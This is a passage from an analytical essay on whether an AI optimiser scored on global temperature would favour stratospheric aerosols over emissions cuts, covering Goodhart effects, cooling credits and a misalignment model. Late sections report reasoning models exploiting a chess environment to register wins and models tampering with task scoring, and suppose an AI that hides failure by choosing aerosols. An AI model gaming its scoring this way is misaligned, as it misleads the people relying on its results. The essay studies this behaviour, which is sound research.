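Governments adopted an official temperature limit of 2 °C in 2010, at a United Nations climate conference in Cancún. Unlike the agents in the policy simulators, they can in principle choose aerosols as well as emissions cuts, though no country yet has the aircraft for a large programme. Their record since then gives some idea of how much of the pull towards aerosols comes from the target itself and how much from the kind of optimiser pursuing it.

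### Temperature and emissions in the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement deals with temperature and emissions in separate articles. Article 2 sets the aim of holding the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. Its two other aims concern adaptation to climate change and the direction of investment. In Article 4, countries aim for global emissions to peak as soon as possible and then fall rapidly, so that in the second half of this century people remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit.

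Article 4 also contains most of what the Paris Agreement requires governments to do. Each country must prepare a national climate pledge, submit a new one every five years and pursue domestic measures to achieve it. Nobody rewards or penalises a country for the global temperature, so its position differs from that of an AI scored only on a temperature reading.

### Whether aerosols could count towards the goal

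The agreement does not mention solar geoengineering, so the legal argument depends on how the two articles relate to each other. The case for counting aerosols toward the target is based on Article 2, which limits the rise in temperature without specifying a method. If Article 2 is read alone, a world with 1.4 °C of warming and a thick layer of sulfate would comply with it.

The legal case against using solar geoengineering to meet the Paris Agreement's temperature goal begins with Article 4, which opens by presenting emissions cuts as the way "to achieve the long-term temperature goal". The agreement also implements the 1992 climate convention, whose objective is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations, not temperature. Under the usual rules of interpretation, lawyers read a treaty's terms in context and in light of its purpose. A plan that used aerosols to limit warming while carbon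 dioxide kept rising would meet the temperature goal but defeat the purpose of the rest of the agreement. Aerosols neither reduce emissions nor remove greenhouse gases, so it is hard to see how a country could count them as mitigation in its pledge.

The second reading seems stronger, but even under it, a country that met its emissions pledges and also used aerosols to lower peak temperature could argue that it was serving both articles. No international court appears to have decided the question.

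### Critics and defenders of the temperature target

In 2014, the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel argued in the journal *Nature* that governments should abandon the 2 °C goal. They considered it practically unachievable and thought it let politicians appear to act while doing little. They also thought temperature was a poor measure of human stress on the climate, because surface warming had slowed since 1998 while greenhouse gases and the heat in the ocean kept increasing. They proposed a set of "vital signs" instead, including carbon dioxide concentrations, ocean heat content and temperatures at high latitudes.

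The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf and others disagreed. Rahmstorf replied that a slowdown of a few years has little bearing on a long-term limit, and that global temperature is well measured and closely related to both emissions and damage. Ocean heat content is an awkward target because it would keep rising for many centuries after the surface had stopped warming. The warming soon resumed, which supports his point about the slowdown.

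His defence has a weakness that mattered less in 2014. Temperature is closely related to emissions only while greenhouse gases cause most of the change, and a large aerosol programme would end that relationship. Of Victor and Kennel's vital signs, carbon dioxide concentration would most clearly distinguish an aerosol plan from an emissions plan.

Reto Knutti and three co-authors argued in *Nature Geoscience* in 2016 that no scientific assessment had shown 2 °C of warming to be safe, and that science alone could not settle whether it was, because that involves judgements about acceptable risk. But they concluded that global temperature was the best quantity for a climate target.

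The geographer Mike Hulme objects to using global temperature as the target. In his 2014 book *Can Science Fix Climate Change?*, he argues that people have come to treat it as something to control, like the setting on a thermostat. Aerosols then look like an obvious way to adjust it. But people live with local weather, and adjusting a global average gives nobody control over the rain on a particular farm.

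Researchers often judge aerosols by average temperature alone. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, notes in its introduction that people frequently define the success of solar geoengineering as limiting or reversing the rise in average temperature. This habit does not necessarily lead to deployment, since governments have had a temperature goal for 16 years without using aerosols.

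### How Make Sunsets equates a gram with a tonne

Make Sunsets, an American company founded in 2022, releases balloons filled with helium and sulfur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. One credit represents one gram of sulfur dioxide, which the company says offsets the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Make Sunsets is weak evidence that a temperature target leads to aerosol use, because its founders set it up to use aerosols. But its credits are an example of measuring aerosols and emissions by their effect on temperature and trading one for the other.

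The company published its calculation in December 2022, and Andrew Lockley (2022) forwarded it to a geoengineering mailing list under the title *Calculating Cooling*:

1. Injecting 1 million tonnes of sulfur a year produces a forcing of −0.62 watts per square metre. Sulfur makes up half the mass of sulfur dioxide, so 1 million tonnes of the gas produces −0.31.
2. Each watt per square metre changes the temperature by 0.7 °C, which gives 0.217 °C of cooling.
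3. The particles last 2.1 years, and 2.1 × 0.217 is about 0.456 °C.
4. Emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45 °C.
5. One million tonnes of sulfur dioxide therefore offsets about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, a ratio of one to a million, or one gram to one tonne.

Olivier Boucher, a French climate scientist, replied on the list that the calculation was "both optimistic and misleading". The third step counts the particles' lifetime twice, because the forcing in the first step is for continuous injection and already reflects how long they stay up. The forcing is also near the top of the published range, and some of the studies he checked give figures of about −0.26 to −0.37. Correcting these two problems changes the result as follows:

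| Version of the calculation | Carbon dioxide offset for a year by one gram |
|---|---|
| As published | 1.0 tonne |
| Lifetime counted once | 0.48 tonnes |
| Lifetime counted once, forcing of −0.35 | 0.27 tonnes |

Boucher's third objection was that the company used a formula meant for steady, continuing injections on a single release. The cooling from one release builds up and fades over several years, so it does not match the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide in any particular year.

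The words "for a year" matter far more than an error of two to four times. Carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries, so offsetting one tonne would mean continuing the releases for hundreds of years, as a contributor who signed himself David told the company. Even on the company's own figures, offsetting a tonne for a century would take 100 credits, or $1,000 at the launch price of $10 each, compared with the $50 a tonne used earlier as an illustrative cost of emissions cuts.

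### What the credits leave out

Diamond, Wanser and Boucher (2023) later made a fuller critique in *“Cooling credits” are not a viable climate solution*. They support research on solar geoengineering but reject the idea that a credit for aerosols can replace a cut in emissions. They illustrate the problem with three simulations in one climate model: one with very high emissions, one with lower emissions, and one that combines the very high emissions with enough aerosol to match the second simulation's temperature. The last two have nearly the same temperature record, so a buyer who looked only at temperature would regard them as interchangeable, even though they differ in rainfall and ocean acidity.

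The side effects also depend on how much material goes into the stratosphere, and where and when, so the effect of a programme of many small releases is not simply the sum of their individual effects. Diamond and colleagues argue that limiting the risks might require central coordination, which would not come from a market of independent sellers with an incentive to release more.

Such an incentive has already gone wrong with carbon credits. According to SRM360's *Cooling Credits*, the European Union's carbon trading scheme paid Chinese chemical companies to avoid emitting HFCs, a group of very powerful greenhouse gases. Some produced more of the gases than they otherwise would have so that they could be paid for cutting more. This closely fits the definition of specification gaming, although people did it without help from AI.

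A seller of cooling credits earns money by the gram released, so its income depends on a proxy for temperature, which is itself a proxy for what people want from the climate. Even the amount that reaches the stratosphere is uncertain. On the mailing list, the climate scientist Daniele Visioni noted that balloons do not always reach the intended altitude, and that nobody outside the company had confirmed any release into the stratosphere. SRM360 says there are still no official standards for checking the claimed cooling.

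### How much the company has released

Make Sunsets has used more than 160 balloons to deliver more than 140 kg of sulfur dioxide since February 2023, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. The company has since put the number of balloons at 213, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* (2026). Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* reports that by November 2025 the company claimed to have sold over 200,000 credits to around 1,000 customers, with two undisclosed buyers taking more than 70% of them.

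These amounts are far too small to affect the climate. Pinatubo released about 100 million times as much sulfur dioxide as 140 kg. Even if one gram did offset a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year, the total would offset less than two minutes of the world's emissions.

The company is also financially small. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets* (2026) reports from the company's unaudited accounts that it had $527,318 in cash in December 2026, enough for an estimated 13 months. Its revenue in November was $10,328.

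### The responses of Mexico and the United States

Make Sunsets carried out its first releases in Mexico in 2022, without asking permission. Popular Science's *Mexico bans solar geoengineering tests after US startup’s unsanctioned ‘science project’* describes two small balloons carrying a total of less than 10 grams of sulfur dioxide. But according to Gizmodo, co-founder Luke Iseman later spoke of a single balloon, and the company then declined to confirm that there had been any.

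On 13 January 2023, the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments and, where necessary, stop them (Conacyt, *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México*, 2023). Iseman told TIME that the company would not launch from Mexico again until it found a way to work with the government. SRM360 points out that the announcement did not define "experiments". It was also a statement of intent, as Carabajal describes it in an academic study of the case, although US officials later called the company "already banned" in Mexico.

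Mexico gave reasons for its ban that a score based on global mean temperature would not capture. A joint statement from April 2023, Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática* (2023), objected that solar geoengineering techniques do not reduce greenhouse gas emissions, create captive markets and could have unequal effects on health, communities and the environment. It also presented the ban as a matter of national sovereignty.

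The United States acted more slowly. In April 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information from the company. EPA's *Government Action*, a July 2025 web page, calls the amount released extraordinarily low but says the agency was reviewing whether it had the power to halt the activity, especially if it grew. Congress has passed no law specifically on solar geoengineering. A 1972 law requires people to report plans to modify the weather at least ten days in advance, but the agency that receives the reports does not regulate the activity. As of 2 December 2026, Green Prophet had found no public federal order shutting the company down.

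In Europe, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended a ban on the sale of cooling credits in December 2024, SRM360 notes.

### Stardust's offer to governments

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is a more serious attempt. It is developing sunlight-reflecting particles, a way to spray them from aircraft, and a monitoring system. It has raised $75 million and wants governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its founders include two physicists who used to work for the Israeli government.

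Stardust has designed two kinds of particle. One is amorphous silica, a common food additive, and the other is calcium carbonate coated in silica. The company estimates that a million tonnes a year would cool the planet by about 0.5 °C and cost roughly $10 billion, according to Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026). The particles would fall out after about a year, so customers would have to keep buying them.

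In the simulations by Lee and colleagues described earlier, half a degree of cooling took nearly 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. Stardust expects the same cooling from about a fifth of that mass. Rzeczpospolita's *Start-up chce ochłodzić Ziemię* reported in September 2026 that Stardust's six technical papers were still awaiting peer review. The company has so far tested its particles only in the laboratory, according to La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global*.

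Stardust says its particles would be safer than sulfate. David Keith, a leading supporter of research on solar geoengineering, told CNN that the company was greatly exaggerating its confidence in this. He also thinks proprietary technology and a profit motive conflict with the openness such research needs. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a physicist at Oxford, says investors' profits should have no part in the decision and that small tests cannot show how the whole planet would respond.

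Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, said in early 2026 that there would be no outdoor tests for the time being and that governments would make any decision to deploy, LatestLY reports. This leaves the choice between aerosols and emissions cuts to Stardust's customers, though the company has an interest in that choice and has lobbied the US government.

### Why no state has used aerosols

No country has tried to cool the planet with aerosols, although some analysts think several have had good reason to. Jeffrey Heninger's case study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. He considers large countries the most likely to act, with a net gain of around $10 billion a year each. A coastal city has less reason to, because it could build flood defences for the same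 money or less, and an oil company would risk losing important markets in a backlash.

Heninger doubts that the two most common objections explain the restraint. One is that aerosols would weaken efforts to cut emissions, but he notes that a rational actor would not have chosen those efforts anyway. The other is that no international body governs the use of aerosols, but large countries often pursue their own interests when the law is unclear.

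Heninger instead attributes the restraint to limits on research. Until 2006, an informal taboo kept almost all work on geoengineering out of scientific journals. The taboo weakened after the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published a paper on the subject, and the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. But most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering, public funders rarely paid for it, and environmental groups, sometimes working with Indigenous groups, persuaded authorities to stop planned outdoor experiments. Heninger argues that large countries are unwilling to risk geoengineering without such experiments.

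This explanation is plausible, but the case for restraint looks weaker for three reasons. At the higher cost estimates given earlier, the expense could cancel out a single country's gain of $10 billion. If Horton and his co-authors are right that only the United States and China could defy strong opposition, the lack of deployment reflects those two countries' choices more than the choices of nearly 200. Both might have held back even without a taboo, because the aircraft were not ready.

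The taboo is also fading. Britain's research agency ARIA committed £57 million to the field in 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the summit as a sign that the field is becoming more public, though it is still divided over deployment. If Heninger is right that a lack of research has held states back, that restraint is now weakening.

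Politics could also override scientific advice in either direction. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) describes four scenarios for 2036 in which rivalry, self-defence or the cost of living influences decisions about aerosols more than climate science does. The 22 experts in a separate assessment for the study did not find deployment plausible as a defensible policy unless countries also cut emissions faster.

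### Which restraints an AI would share

Heninger wrote his study to ask whether people might similarly refrain from building human-level AI, not how an AI with a temperature target would behave. His account is still useful here because each restraint affects a different stage of an aerosol programme.

The taboo on geoengineering research depended on scientists who cared about their reputations and funders who followed their advice. A numerical optimiser such as MIND has no reputation to protect. A language model may have absorbed people's wariness of geoengineering from its training data, but nobody appears to have tested whether this would outweigh an explicit temperature target.

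**Law.** No treaty deals specifically with aerosol injection, and most governments have no rules on it. The parties to the United Nations biodiversity convention agreed to a moratorium on geoengineering in 2010, but it is not binding and the United States is not a party to the convention. Governments can agree on rules when they want to. In 2013, after several start-ups had announced plans to sell credits for fertilising the ocean with iron, they agreed to allow research on it but not commercial use. Similar rules for aerosol injection would stop an AI's owner from carrying out an aerosol plan, but they would affect the AI's choice of plan only if the designers made legality a condition.

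**Liability.** A government that sprayed aerosols might face claims from any country that later had a drought, whether or not the aerosols had caused it. An AI has no money to lose, so liability would influence its plan only as an estimated cost to its owner. That estimate might be low because it is hard to prove what caused a particular drought.

**Public opposition.** Protest has stopped experiments by influencing the committees and governments that had to approve them. It would work the same way against an AI's plan, because spraying aerosols on a large scale requires aircraft, airports, many workers and a government willing to defend the programme. But opponents would need to learn of the plan early enough to respond before the spraying began.

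Most of these restraints would therefore affect whether people carried out an AI's plan, not which plan it recommended. They would offer the least protection if a government that already had the aircraft and wanted quick results asked an AI for the cheapest way to stay below 1.5 °C.

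## Whether choosing aerosols is a Goodhart effect

The cases so far differ in the optimiser's goal and in the options it had. The table compares them.

| Optimiser | Objective | Action set | What it chose | What the score omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modellers in GeoMIP's experiment G1 | Pre-industrial energy balance, and so temperature | Dimming the Sun | 3.5–5.0% less sunlight | Rainfall, ocean acidity |
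| Solver in the economic model MIND | Lowest cost below 2 °C | Emissions cuts and aerosols | Almost entirely aerosols | Rainfall, ocean acidity |
| The same solver with rainfall guardrails | Lowest cost below 2 °C, with limits on regional rainfall | Emissions cuts and aerosols | A mix of both, with a third as much aerosol | Seasonal rainfall, ocean acidity |
| Solver in the economic model DICE | Lowest combined cost of climate damage and policy | Emissions cuts, carbon removal and aerosols | All three, with later emissions cuts | Ocean acidity |
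| Feedback controllers | Up to three temperature measures | Aerosols at several latitudes | Whatever dose met the targets | Rainfall, ocean currents, ocean acidity |
| Reinforcement learning agent of Quan and colleagues | Temperature and water at each latitude | Aerosols at seven latitudes | A heavy early dose if warming had already happened | Speed of the build-up, ocean acidity |
| Search systems tested by Zhang and colleagues | Temperature, cost, equity and stable prices | A carbon price | Prices from zero upwards | Rainfall, ocean acidity |
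| Governments under the Paris Agreement | A temperature limit and an emissions goal | Both, in principle | Some emissions cuts and no aerosols | Not applicable, as they have no single score |
| Make Sunsets | Income from cooling credits | Sulfur dioxide balloons | More than 140 kg released | Rainfall, ocean acidity, carbon dioxide's long lifetime |

Only the two economic models and the governments could choose between aerosols and emissions cuts. Of these, only MIND without guardrails had a goal that depended solely on temperature and cost, and it chose aerosols almost exclusively. The direct evidence for the argument about aerosols therefore comes from one numerical solver using an assumed price. However, any other cost-minimiser given the same price and goal should make the same choice.

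### What aerosols do to temperature as a proxy

A small model shows how aerosols could weaken the link between temperature and climate damage. As in the discussion of rainfall, let C be the warming that carbon dioxide would cause alone and S the cooling from aerosols, so that the actual warming is T = C − S. Suppose the total damage is:

D = hT + rC + eS

Here h is the damage from each degree of actual warming, r is the remaining harm (such as acidification) from the carbon dioxide that causes each degree of warming, and e is the harm from the side effects of each degree of aerosol cooling. Real damage doesn't rise linearly, but the model is enough to separate the three kinds.

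If nobody uses aerosols, S is zero and T equals C. The damage is then (h + r)T, so temperature tracks it perfectly and looks like an excellent target. Once aerosols are available, the relationship breaks:

- One degree of cooling from emissions cuts lowers the damage by h + r.
- One degree of cooling from aerosols lowers it by h − e.

With illustrative values of h = 10, r = 4 and e = 1, these are 14 and 9. An AI scored on temperature counts them as equal.

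### Which type of Goodhart effect it is

The causal type fits best, because the intervention changes the connection between temperature and damage. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this type can occur even when the designer understands the system. A designer could know exactly how carbon dioxide, temperature and acidity are related, and that relationship would still no longer hold once the AI started spraying aerosols.

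They divide the causal type into three forms. The closest to aerosols is metric manipulation, in which someone changes the metric directly and nothing else, as when a teacher alters students' grades without improving their learning. Aerosols are similar in that they lower the temperature but leave in place the carbon dioxide that acidifies the ocean. The resemblance is only partial, because heat itself does damage, so lowering the temperature has some benefit. In the illustrative model, tampering with the world's thermometers would lower the damage by 0, aerosols by 9 and emissions cuts by 14.

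If the designers never thought of aerosols, the case also matches what Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In a normal cobra effect, a regulator rewards an agent according to a metric, and the agent finds another cause of that metric that the regulator had not observed or had treated as constant. Stratospheric sulfate fits this description because, apart from occasional large eruptions, it has varied little while carbon dioxide and temperature rose together. The cobra effect is classed as adversarial because the two parties have different goals, but the agent need not be hostile. MIND is not an example, because its designers added the aerosols on purpose.

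At high doses, the extremal type also becomes relevant. Manheim and Garrabrant describe how a simple formula can fit well in the range where people have data but fail outside it, because terms that were too small to notice become large. Suppose the side effects are S² instead of S. One degree of aerosol cooling still lowers the damage by 9, but the net benefit, 10S − S², peaks at 5 °C of cooling and falls to zero at 10 °C. Tests of small programmes would have given little warning of this.

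Extremal effects usually occur when the proxy itself reaches an extreme value, but an AI that holds warming at 1.5 °C keeps the temperature close to today's. The combination of this familiar temperature with very high carbon dioxide and a thick layer of sulfate is unusual. The account in *Embedded Agency* (2019) fits this case better, because it describes optimisation that leaves the range of conditions in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. It adds that such failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply.

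The faulty readings in GCAM-Gym illustrated the regressional Goodhart effect, which could also affect an AI that picked the best of several hundred simulated aerosol programmes.

In the result by El-Mhamdi and Hoang described earlier, over-optimising a measure is merely useless when the gaps between measure and goal are normally distributed, but harmful when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation on principle, because nobody can find in advance the point at which more optimisation becomes harmful.

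That conclusion seems too strong for this case, because the discrepancy between global temperature and climate damage is not an unknown random quantity. Chemists can calculate most of the acidification, and climate models give at least a rough range for rainfall. In the simple model, aerosols become worse than doing nothing when e exceeds h, and researchers can try to estimate both. The claim by Maier and colleagues applies better to side effects that nobody has thought of yet.

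### The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Goodhart's law describes how a proxy fails but not what happens to the things it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove two results about this. Their model has a human, who cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot, whose score depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. It makes four main assumptions:

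1. The human always prefers more of every attribute.
2. Resources are limited. A function of all the attributes, which rises with each of them, must not exceed a fixed value, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
3. Each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
4. The robot's score rises with every attribute it includes, and the robot keeps improving that score as far as it can.

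The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the score and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the score includes. The score would rise, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example of a robot recommending online content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. The human values the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The robot's score counts only revenue and engagement. If those two start at 2 each and the others at about 6.8 each, the total is 17.6. As the robot shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal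 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The robot's score rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1.

The second theorem gives the condition under which the minimum is too low to be tolerable. Loosely, if changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, the human's welfare ends up below any chosen level. This holds however the robot searches. The condition is met, for example, when each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it uses, the more of it there is.

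### Whether the climate fits the model

An AI that minimises cost under a temperature limit is scored on cost and temperature. The score omits other attributes, including ocean carbonate, which corals and shellfish need.

A temperature limit breaks the fourth assumption, because the score stops improving once warming is below the limit. This matters little if the AI is also scored on cost, since the proof needs only one scored attribute where more is always better, and money is enough. An AI scored only on the limit would have no reason to trade away the ocean or to protect it.

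Aerosols bear on the second assumption because they let the AI sacrifice carbonate to save money, even though they don't acidify the ocean themselves. Without aerosols, the AI has to cut emissions to meet its temperature limit, and the cuts protect the ocean even though the score doesn't include it. The AI can't save money by letting carbonate fall, because the same carbon dioxide would also break the limit. With aerosols, it can cancel the cuts, keep the money and stay below the limit while carbonate falls. Adding aerosols to the action set therefore makes the climate fit the theorem much more closely.

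The prediction about minimums needs adjusting, because MIND did not drive carbonate to the lowest physically possible level. Carbon dioxide followed nearly the same course as with no climate policy and rose no further, since burning coal that nobody needs doesn't save money. The effective minimum is therefore the carbonate level the ocean would reach with no climate policy, and it rises as clean energy gets cheaper. The second theorem's unlimited loss does not carry over, but a narrower claim does: the AI gives up every emissions cut that costs money and whose remaining benefits are missing from the score.

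Rainfall fits the assumptions less well. A drier Amazonia saves money only while a limit on how dry it can get would restrict the use of aerosols. Once aerosols have replaced the emissions cuts, further drying gains the AI nothing. Some places might get rainfall that suits them better, so the first assumption, that more is always better, also fails.

Stopping is also easier in the model than it would be in the real climate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human who regularly updates the score can gain from the robot's work, provided the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. At each update, the human picks the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. The human can also switch the robot off at any time, which freezes the model's world in its current state, whereas switching off a large aerosol programme would let the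 temperature rebound. A designer who noticed the ocean's decline after 50 years could change the AI's goal, but the spraying would have to continue until carbon dioxide came down.

### Heat deaths and the choice of baseline

If heat kills people and aerosols reduce heat, choosing aerosols may be a real improvement rather than a Goodhart effect. Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, tried to estimate how many lives aerosols would save.

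The researchers simulated a doubling of carbon dioxide, which warmed the world by 2.5 °C, and then dimmed the Sun by 1.7%, which removed 2.2 °C of that warming. To estimate deaths in 24,378 regions, they applied a statistical relationship between temperature and deaths, based on records from 40 countries. They used projected populations and incomes for 2080 and assumed that people had adapted to the climate they lived in.

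In the central estimate, each degree of cooling prevented more than 400,000 deaths a year. The 90% range runs from 1.2 million additional deaths to 2.7 million fewer. Cooling also increases deaths from cold, so the benefits are uneven. For each degree of cooling, Delhi had 4 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people and Boston had 14 more. On average, about 65% of the world's population lived in places where the death rate fell, mostly hot, poor regions.

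Stratospheric sulfate would also cause some deaths, through air pollution and extra ultraviolet light. Harding and colleagues used an earlier estimate of 26,000 such deaths a year for each degree of cooling. Their central estimate of the benefit is about 13 times as large, but because of the uncertainty, they put the chance that the benefit exceeds these risks at only 61%.

A second climate model, with simulated sulfate and a feedback controller, gave a weaker result. In the 2050s, each degree of cooling prevented only 0.1 deaths per 100,000 people, which is indistinguishable from zero. Once the direct risks are counted, the programme slightly increased the death rate in the 2040s and reduced it by the end of the century. The benefit was smaller partly because the controller kept the tropics from cooling too much relative to the poles. The uniform dimming had cooled the tropics more than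 emissions cuts would have. That extra cooling is an error if the aim is to restore the old climate, but it saves lives in places that are already too hot. Harding and colleagues argue that cooling the planet evenly is not objectively the right goal.

These estimates are a reason to take the aerosol plan seriously, though a 61% chance is far from proof. *Solar geoengineering as part of an overall strategy* (MacMartin, 2018) supports the same view with evidence about the physical climate. It draws on earlier simulations to assess a world that would otherwise peak near 3 °C but uses solar geoengineering to stay at 1.5 °C. In many respects, including regional temperature and rainfall, that world is closer to one that reached 1.5 °C through emissions cuts than either is to the 3 °C world.

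Aerosols probably help compared with unchecked warming. Whether they help as much as emissions cuts depends on which effects are counted. For deaths from heat and cold alone, Harding and colleagues found no evidence that a degree of aerosol cooling saves fewer lives than a degree of cooling from emissions cuts, and it may save slightly more. But burning less fossil fuel also cleans the air. Andy Haines estimated, as noted earlier, that a complete phase-out would prevent 3.5 million deaths a year, more than eight times the figure for one degree of aerosol cooling. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two numbers refer to different decades and filters could prevent some of the pollution deaths without a phase-out. Harding and colleagues also say that geoengineering cannot substitute for emissions cuts, because it leaves other long-term effects of carbon dioxide in place.

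The simple damage model can cover both baselines and everything in between. Let d be the amount of emissions cuts, measured in degrees of avoided warming, that each degree of aerosol cooling displaces. Carbon dioxide then causes d degrees more warming, and the actual temperature changes by d − 1. For each degree of aerosol cooling, the change in damage is:

ΔD = h(d − 1) + rd + e

With the same illustrative values as before (h = 10, r = 4, e = 1), this gives:

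| How the aerosols affect emissions cuts | d | Change in damage |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts displaced | 0 | −9 |
| Half a degree of cuts displaced | 0.5 | −2 |
| Break-even | 0.64 | 0 |
| A full degree of cuts displaced | 1 | +5 |

Using aerosols where warming would otherwise go unchecked belongs in the first row, because there are no emissions cuts to displace. A programme that adds aerosols to cuts that would have happened anyway also belongs there. Using aerosols to replace emissions cuts belongs in the last row.

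A temperature limit affects which row an AI ends up in. If the AI minimises cost and keeps the planet exactly at its limit, each degree of aerosol cooling allows one more degree of warming from carbon dioxide, so d is 1. Using aerosols on top of the cuts would have reduced the damage, but under this goal the AI has no reason to go below the limit, and doing so would cost more.

Under the guardrails used by Khabbazan and colleagues, with a 10% margin, the planet ended at about 1.5 °C of warming with roughly 0.8 °C of aerosol cooling. Carbon dioxide alone would therefore have warmed it by about 2.3 °C, instead of the 2 °C allowed without aerosols. The aerosols displaced about 0.3 °C of emissions cuts, which makes d roughly 0.4. With the illustrative values, damage then falls by 3.4 for each degree of aerosol cooling instead of rising by 5.

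None of this includes the money saved. In MIND, emissions cuts alone cost a little over 1% of consumption. A designer who thought protecting the ocean and rainfall was worth less than that could accept even the outcome in the last row.

### Whether a capable AI would know what its designers meant

A modern language model is trained on a lot of text about climate policy. If it were told to keep warming below 1.5 °C, it could probably infer that most people who set such a goal have emissions cuts in mind, and that many of them care about the ocean. So one might expect the problem to disappear as AI systems become more capable.

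This reply is sound for an AI that acts on its understanding of a request, but not for one that selects plans by their score. Knowledge of what the designers wanted affects the second AI's choice only if it changes the score. MIND's solver represents only equations. A reinforcement learning agent might accurately understand what its designers wanted and still have learned to do whatever earned reward in training.

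Several experiments suggest that language models can know what users want and still not do it. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which researchers told models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win after inferring that they could not beat the engine legally. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that some models tampered with the timing or scoring of programming tasks. When METR asked them about the tampering, they recognised that users would not have wanted it.

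However, in the chess study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The small models in the environmental policy games described earlier mostly kept to their assigned roles, even when the visible payoffs were higher for other choices. These experiments show that both kinds of behaviour occur, but not which to expect from a current system advising on climate, because all of these models date from 2025 or before and none of the experiments involved a temperature target.

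The chess result suggests that the risk would be greatest when an AI concludes that the intended method cannot work, because that is when the models turned to the exploit. In MIND, emissions cuts could not meet the temperature goal when climate sensitivity was above 3.75 °C. An AI in that position would have a strong reason to spray aerosols if it had learned to avoid reporting failure.

Maier and colleagues argue that a trained model almost never satisfies its training objective exactly, because its data, size and training time are limited. They treat this as a further source of danger. But an AI trained on a temperature score may have learned some other aim, which could make it either more or less inclined to use aerosols than an AI that pursued the score itself.

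Even an AI that sincerely tried to follow its designers' intentions would have to decide what those intentions were. People who support the 1.5 °C limit disagree about geoengineering, as the legal debate over the Paris Agreement shows. Asking the designers would often be better than guessing, and it would leave the decision with them.

### An AI that only gives advice

An AI that writes reports cannot fly aircraft, and anyone who followed its advice would still face the legal and political obstacles described in the previous section before spraying. Designers who don't want an aerosol plan can read it and reject it. This objection largely holds for a plan that openly proposes spraying sulfur next year.

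It is weaker for long-term plans. Until the planet reached 2 °C, MIND's plan consisted almost entirely of forgoing emissions cuts. A government could follow the early decades of such a plan without owning any aircraft to release aerosols, and a recommendation to close coal plants in 2050 instead of 2030 might look like ordinary caution about costs. The aerosols would appear only in the plan's later years or in an assumption of the model behind it.

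Suppose a government accepted this advice and its successors refused to spray. The delay in cutting emissions would already have committed the world to more warming. Putting off a halving of carbon dioxide emissions for 20 years, for example, would add 0.18 °C of lasting warming. The successors would also face a harder choice than the first government did, because the remaining emissions cuts would have to be faster and more expensive.

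How an adviser presents its options also matters. If it ranks plans by temperature and cost, the aerosol plan comes first, and readers will see what the ranking leaves out only if they already know about ocean acidification and changes in rainfall. Many climate officials know about both, but a city council or investment fund using the same tool might not, though neither could deploy aerosols itself.

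The first four premises of the argument can therefore all hold for an AI adviser, and it can still recommend the plan. Whether harm follows depends on the plan's readers, and on whether they can see from the plan that it relies on aerosols later, before they postpone any emissions cuts.

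## Climate goals that aerosols alone cannot meet

A designer who objects to the aerosol plan can change the AI's goal. The work of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggests testing the new goal by finding the cheapest plan that satisfies it, then looking for damage to things the goal leaves out.

### A limit on carbon dioxide

A simple version of the 1992 climate convention's goal of stabilising greenhouse gases would be:

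minimise cost, with CO₂ ≤ 450 parts per million in every year

At the current rate of increase, carbon dioxide would reach this limit in about nine years. Aerosols cannot stop the rise, but the extra carbon stored in a cooler world would offset about six years of it by 2100, according to the lowest of the earlier estimates. So even this AI might have some use for aerosols.

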